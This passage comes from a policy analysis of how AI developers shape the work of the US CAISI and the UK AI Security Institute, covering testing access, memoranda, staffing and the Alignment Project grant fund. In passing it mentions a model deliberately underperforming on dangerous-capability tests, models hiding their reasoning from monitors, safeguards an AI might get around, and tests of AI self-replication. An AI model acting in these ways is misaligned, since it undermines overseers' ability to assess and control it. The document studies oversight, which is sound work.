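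Scale then ran about 30 advanced models on the test. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could have a dangerous use. The researchers had expected more refusals as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

The idea for the partnership came out of Scale's early dealings with the institute, but the government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, said the company had asked which area of national security to start with. He has some reason to present the government as being in charge, since Scale hopes to build similar tests in other fields, but his account fits the rest of the evidence. Within that subject, Scale did much of the work and made many smaller decisions about what counts as a dangerous question.

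### A point of contact with little power

Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. A developer with a concern about testing should therefore, in principle, go to CAISI first, but the most important decisions of 2026 were made outside CAISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but several presidential advisers and business leaders had competed to influence it. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its findings apparently had little effect. Companies with access to the White House had less need to persuade a testing centre whose advice officials could ignore. The article argues for a stronger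 CAISI and relies partly on unnamed sources, but it names many of the officials involved.

CAISI is also small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. The British institute has nearly six times that amount and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, excludes the loan and puts the British budget at eight times CAISI's. The two ratios are consistent, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

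In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although a weak tester might seem to suit a developer. One reason may be that OpenAI would rather deal with one capable federal office than with many state regulators, though its reasons are not clear from its request.

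CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as director. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. So former company staff can hold senior technical posts at CAISI, but the White House can remove them if it dislikes their former employer.

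In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. The ban may not have been complete, since CAISI's assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 appeared in July. Without the reports, outsiders cannot easily tell which risks CAISI studies in American models or whether a developer has persuaded it to drop a risk.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that gave agencies other than CAISI the lead in testing models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring these abilities, and also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". CAISI may still contribute, since JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government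 access to frontier AI models* lists the Commerce Department among those with duties under this part of the order. Transformer reported in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards that followed.

Once the agencies decide that a model is above the threshold, they ask its developer for access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government can then examine the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that this leaves no qualified outsider in a position to catch mistakes, and wants independent research centres to assess the standards.

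Developers can't shape these tests through the usual public drafts and comments because the process is classified, but they can refuse to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or permission before a company develops or distributes a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by early August.

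Industry may also have influenced the order. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had planned to sign on 21 May. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Sacks is a technology investor with many contacts in the industry, but it is unclear whether any developer had asked him to intervene. If one had, its influence would have come through the president's circle rather than its seat in the consortium.

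### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists its main commitments as internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards. The accord could eventually create demand for CAISI's research, because auditors need reliable tests, but there is no sign yet that it has changed what CAISI studies. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

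Other changes that autumn may matter more. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to recommend federal policy on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has yet shown that either has happened.

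### Where companies get to decide

The table applies the five channels of influence to the American arrangement.

| Channel | What companies do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Join the consortium's task groups | Little, since NIST sets the groups' subjects |
| Money | Put staff time into joint research, ask Congress for more funding | How much of their own effort to contribute |
| Drafting | Help with early drafts and comment on guidance | Much of the final text, where private bodies write the standard |
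| Access to models | Supply models, often without full safeguards | Whether to take part in testing |
| People | Former staff take posts at CAISI | No appointments, which officials control |

Companies have their best chance to decide the content of technical work during drafting. NIST's zero drafts are only a starting point, and private-sector standards bodies complete them. If a consortium group drafted a standard requiring developers to record every test a model failed, company representatives in the standards body could narrow the requirement to failures that affect customers. NIST could argue against the change but could not simply overrule them.

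CAISI has taken a similar approach to AI agents. In February 2026 it started an initiative to promote "industry-led" standards. The initiative also includes research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. CAISI asked the public for evidence on threats, safeguards and assessment methods. The government chose the subject but left industry a large part in deciding what a secure agent should do.

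Companies have less control over CAISI's own guidance. On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Anyone, including developers, can suggest changes, but CAISI decides which to accept.

Access is the only channel through which a single company can stop research the government has chosen to pursue. Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a new model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The most useful evidence might be the model's internal calculations, which CAISI can't see unless the developer shares them. If the developer cited trade secrets and shared only the model's answers, CAISI would have to run a weaker test or none.

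## What say do companies have in the British arrangement?

Companies cannot join UK AISI the way they join NIST's consortium or China's AI Industry Alliance, because the British institute has no membership body. It is a research team inside the government, and developers deal with it individually. They give it access to their models, sign memoranda, do joint research with its staff and, since 2025, pay into a grant fund it runs.

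### How the institute sets its agenda

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee's letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was addressed to the Cabinet Office and a department that combines business, science and trade, so the institute's place in government may be changing. It answers to ministers in either case.

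NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its budget is several times CAISI's. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted about 100 employees in May, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone.

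In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the AI Security Institute says it looks for risks that the most advanced AI makes worse and that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also considers whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on the solution. The agenda covers six fields: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, other crime, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the effects of AI on society and the economy, and AI that manipulates people.

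The institute may change this list after hearing from "governments, society and national security". It doesn't name companies as a separate source of advice, though "society" is broad enough to include them. It keeps part of its agenda secret, including the details of its work on dangerous science, so outsiders can't judge who influenced that part.

In the work on cyberattacks, developers are mostly involved at the end, after the institute has decided what to look for. The institute's staff draw up attack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government specialists, work out which abilities a model would need in each scenario, and build tests of those abilities. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests. Human experts also question the models directly, because automated tests often miss what a model can do with skilled help. Developers then receive the findings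 and can use them to improve their safeguards.

Developers have more to contribute on loss of control. The institute's staff talk regularly with them to find out which safeguards an AI system might get around. A developer that described its monitoring in detail could well draw the institute's attention to weaknesses in that kind of monitoring. The institute's alignment team also looks for gaps in existing safety methods, many of which come from developers. It turns these gaps into problems that other researchers can work on, as the institute explained when it published the agenda.

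### Access to unreleased models

Developers give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily, as American developers do with CAISI. In a June debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

Depending on this goodwill does not seem to have made the testers lenient. The Star reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They share their results with the developers, who try to fix the problems and report back.

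In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which showed the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

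The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October, Narayan announced that talks with Washington had secured access to the latest generation of models, and that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he did not promise that the access would last. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

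A developer can therefore stop the institute from studying a particular model, and in practice the developer's government can too. Anthropic appears to have been following the White House's request in the Mythos 5.1 case, so the case isn't evidence that the company wanted to steer British research.

### Four memoranda

The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with developers. The first was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Similar memoranda followed with the Canadian developer Cohere and with OpenAI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes furthest on joint research.

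| Company | Date | What it proposes for UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Continued research on AI's capabilities and security risks |
| Cohere | Published 16 June 2025 | Possible research on societal resilience, capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme, safety research and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Priority access to models, exchange of technical information, joint research |

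All four are voluntary and have no legal force. Google DeepMind's lasts 36 months and creates no financial commitments.

*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by Google DeepMind staff members Isaac and Larter (2025), names three subjects for the joint research: how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, how models can harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly, and how AI affects the economy. The researchers plan to study the economic effects by simulating real work tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives reasoning and the economy as examples of the first joint projects. It doesn't mention wellbeing, though its list may not be complete.

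Neither side has said who proposed which subject. The institute had worked with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring a model's reasoning earlier that year, and its May agenda covered AI's effects on the economy and its influence on people, so the memorandum probably didn't introduce an entirely new subject. It could still affect how much time the institute's researchers spend on each subject, since a project is easier to start with a developer's data and private models.

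Companies also help draft joint publications, so their researchers can influence how a paper defines a problem and which solutions it recommends. The institute wants to turn its main findings into best practice and international standards. But it builds many of its own tests, including a set of 50 tasks related to whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet.

The memoranda create a possible conflict of interest because they cover much more than safety. Google DeepMind said it would seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and OpenAI may help to build computing infrastructure. A government that wants these things from a company has a reason not to embarrass it with harsh test results. The Google DeepMind memorandum partly addresses this by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts.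 None of the four memoranda gives a company any say over what the institute reports.

### Staff from the companies

UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with academics and intelligence staff. Someone who has worked at a developer knows how its models fail and may share former colleagues' views about which problems are important. This probably affects the institute's research in many small ways, but the companies don't choose which of their former employees it hires.

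Moves in the other direction have raised concern in Parliament. In September 2026 Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee, wrote to the government after the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, resigned. He asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior policy posts and major technology companies, especially in AI. The same question also applies to UK AISI, whose staff could probably earn more at the companies they test.

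### Who pays for the Alignment Project

Companies put money into British safety research mainly through the Alignment Project, a grant fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The Project funds research on how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

The fund began with over £15 million. In February 2026 new backers added £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI, bringing the total to about £27 million. The other backers include public research agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities and private investors. Four of the contributors are companies that develop AI or sell computing power for it.

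| Company | Joined | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources, amount not published |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Funding, amount not published |

The figures for Amazon come from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and those for OpenAI come from its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

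Companies have supplied at least a fifth of the fund, and quite possibly more than a third. OpenAI's payment alone is about 21% of the £27 million. If Amazon provides its full £5 million in credits, the two companies' share is about 39% if the £27 million includes the credits, or about 33% of £32 million if it doesn't. Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions would raise the company share further.

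### Who chooses the projects

The AI Security Institute wrote the list of research questions for applicants. Its *Our priority research areas* explains that some subjects have more detail because the institute's staff or their collaborators have worked on them. It also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit research group. A company can therefore influence the applications by publishing a good list of open problems.

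Seven outside experts "guide the direction and research focus" of the Project, according to the AI Security Institute. Five of them have no listed post at a large developer. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, although Google is not a named funder. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. He was already an adviser when the Project began, seven months before OpenAI announced its grant. Levine's and Kolter's positions are the closest the British arrangement comes to company seats, but they hold them as individuals and advise only on the Project, not on the institute's other research.

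The institute selected projects in two rounds. It received more than 800 short applications from 42 countries and judged whether each was relevant, feasible, original, useful in practice and within the team's abilities. It then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and gave each one a research sponsor, who helped improve the proposal over four weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals without the sponsors' involvement. Sixty projects won grants, fewer than 8% of the original applications.

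Companies that help fund the grants may have some influence over which projects go ahead. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and other funders may also set different terms for their grants. If the panel narrowly rejected a plan for detecting when a model hides its reasoning, a company on the list of funders that rated the plan highly might be able to pay for it alone. A company would find it harder to block a project that the government wanted to fund. Whether Amazon or Anthropic scored any applications in the first round is not public.

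OpenAI probably had little influence over that round. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can be funded. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, because the institute had published the research questions and collected the applications months before the grant. At the average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's money would cover roughly 12 of the 60 projects.

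### What the fund paid for

The successful projects range from mathematics and economics to cognitive science. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them.

LawZero, a non-profit, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the Project's seven advisers. The announcement doesn't explain how the institute dealt with his two roles.

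A group including economists from Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If it works, developers could use it in their own models, so companies could benefit from the fund whether or not they chose the projects.

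Company backing had made the Project's first round larger, but by late 2026 it had not secured a second. The Project had by then awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The government had promised a second round for the summer, but in a later version of *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

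### From "safety" to "security"

UK AISI's best-documented change of direction came in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and stressed that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech.

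Meyer's (2025) headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, overstated how much the institute's work changed. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's May agenda still covered loss of control, manipulation and effects on society, and the Alignment Project followed in July. But the agenda also strongly emphasized crime and national security, and the Home Office and law enforcement helped identify the threats.

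Kyle's explanation is the only official one, but other motives are plausible. Donald Trump had returned to office a month earlier, and British ministers may have wanted a name his administration would prefer. The American institute kept "safety" in its name until June, so they weren't copying it.

Companies are a less likely cause of the change. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported the renaming and the Anthropic memorandum as parts of the same AI plan. The memorandum, which Anthropic's chief executive signed on 13 February, already used the new name, so the company probably knew about the change before the public did. But it only commits the two sides to continue their existing joint research, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic asked for the new name or for different priorities.
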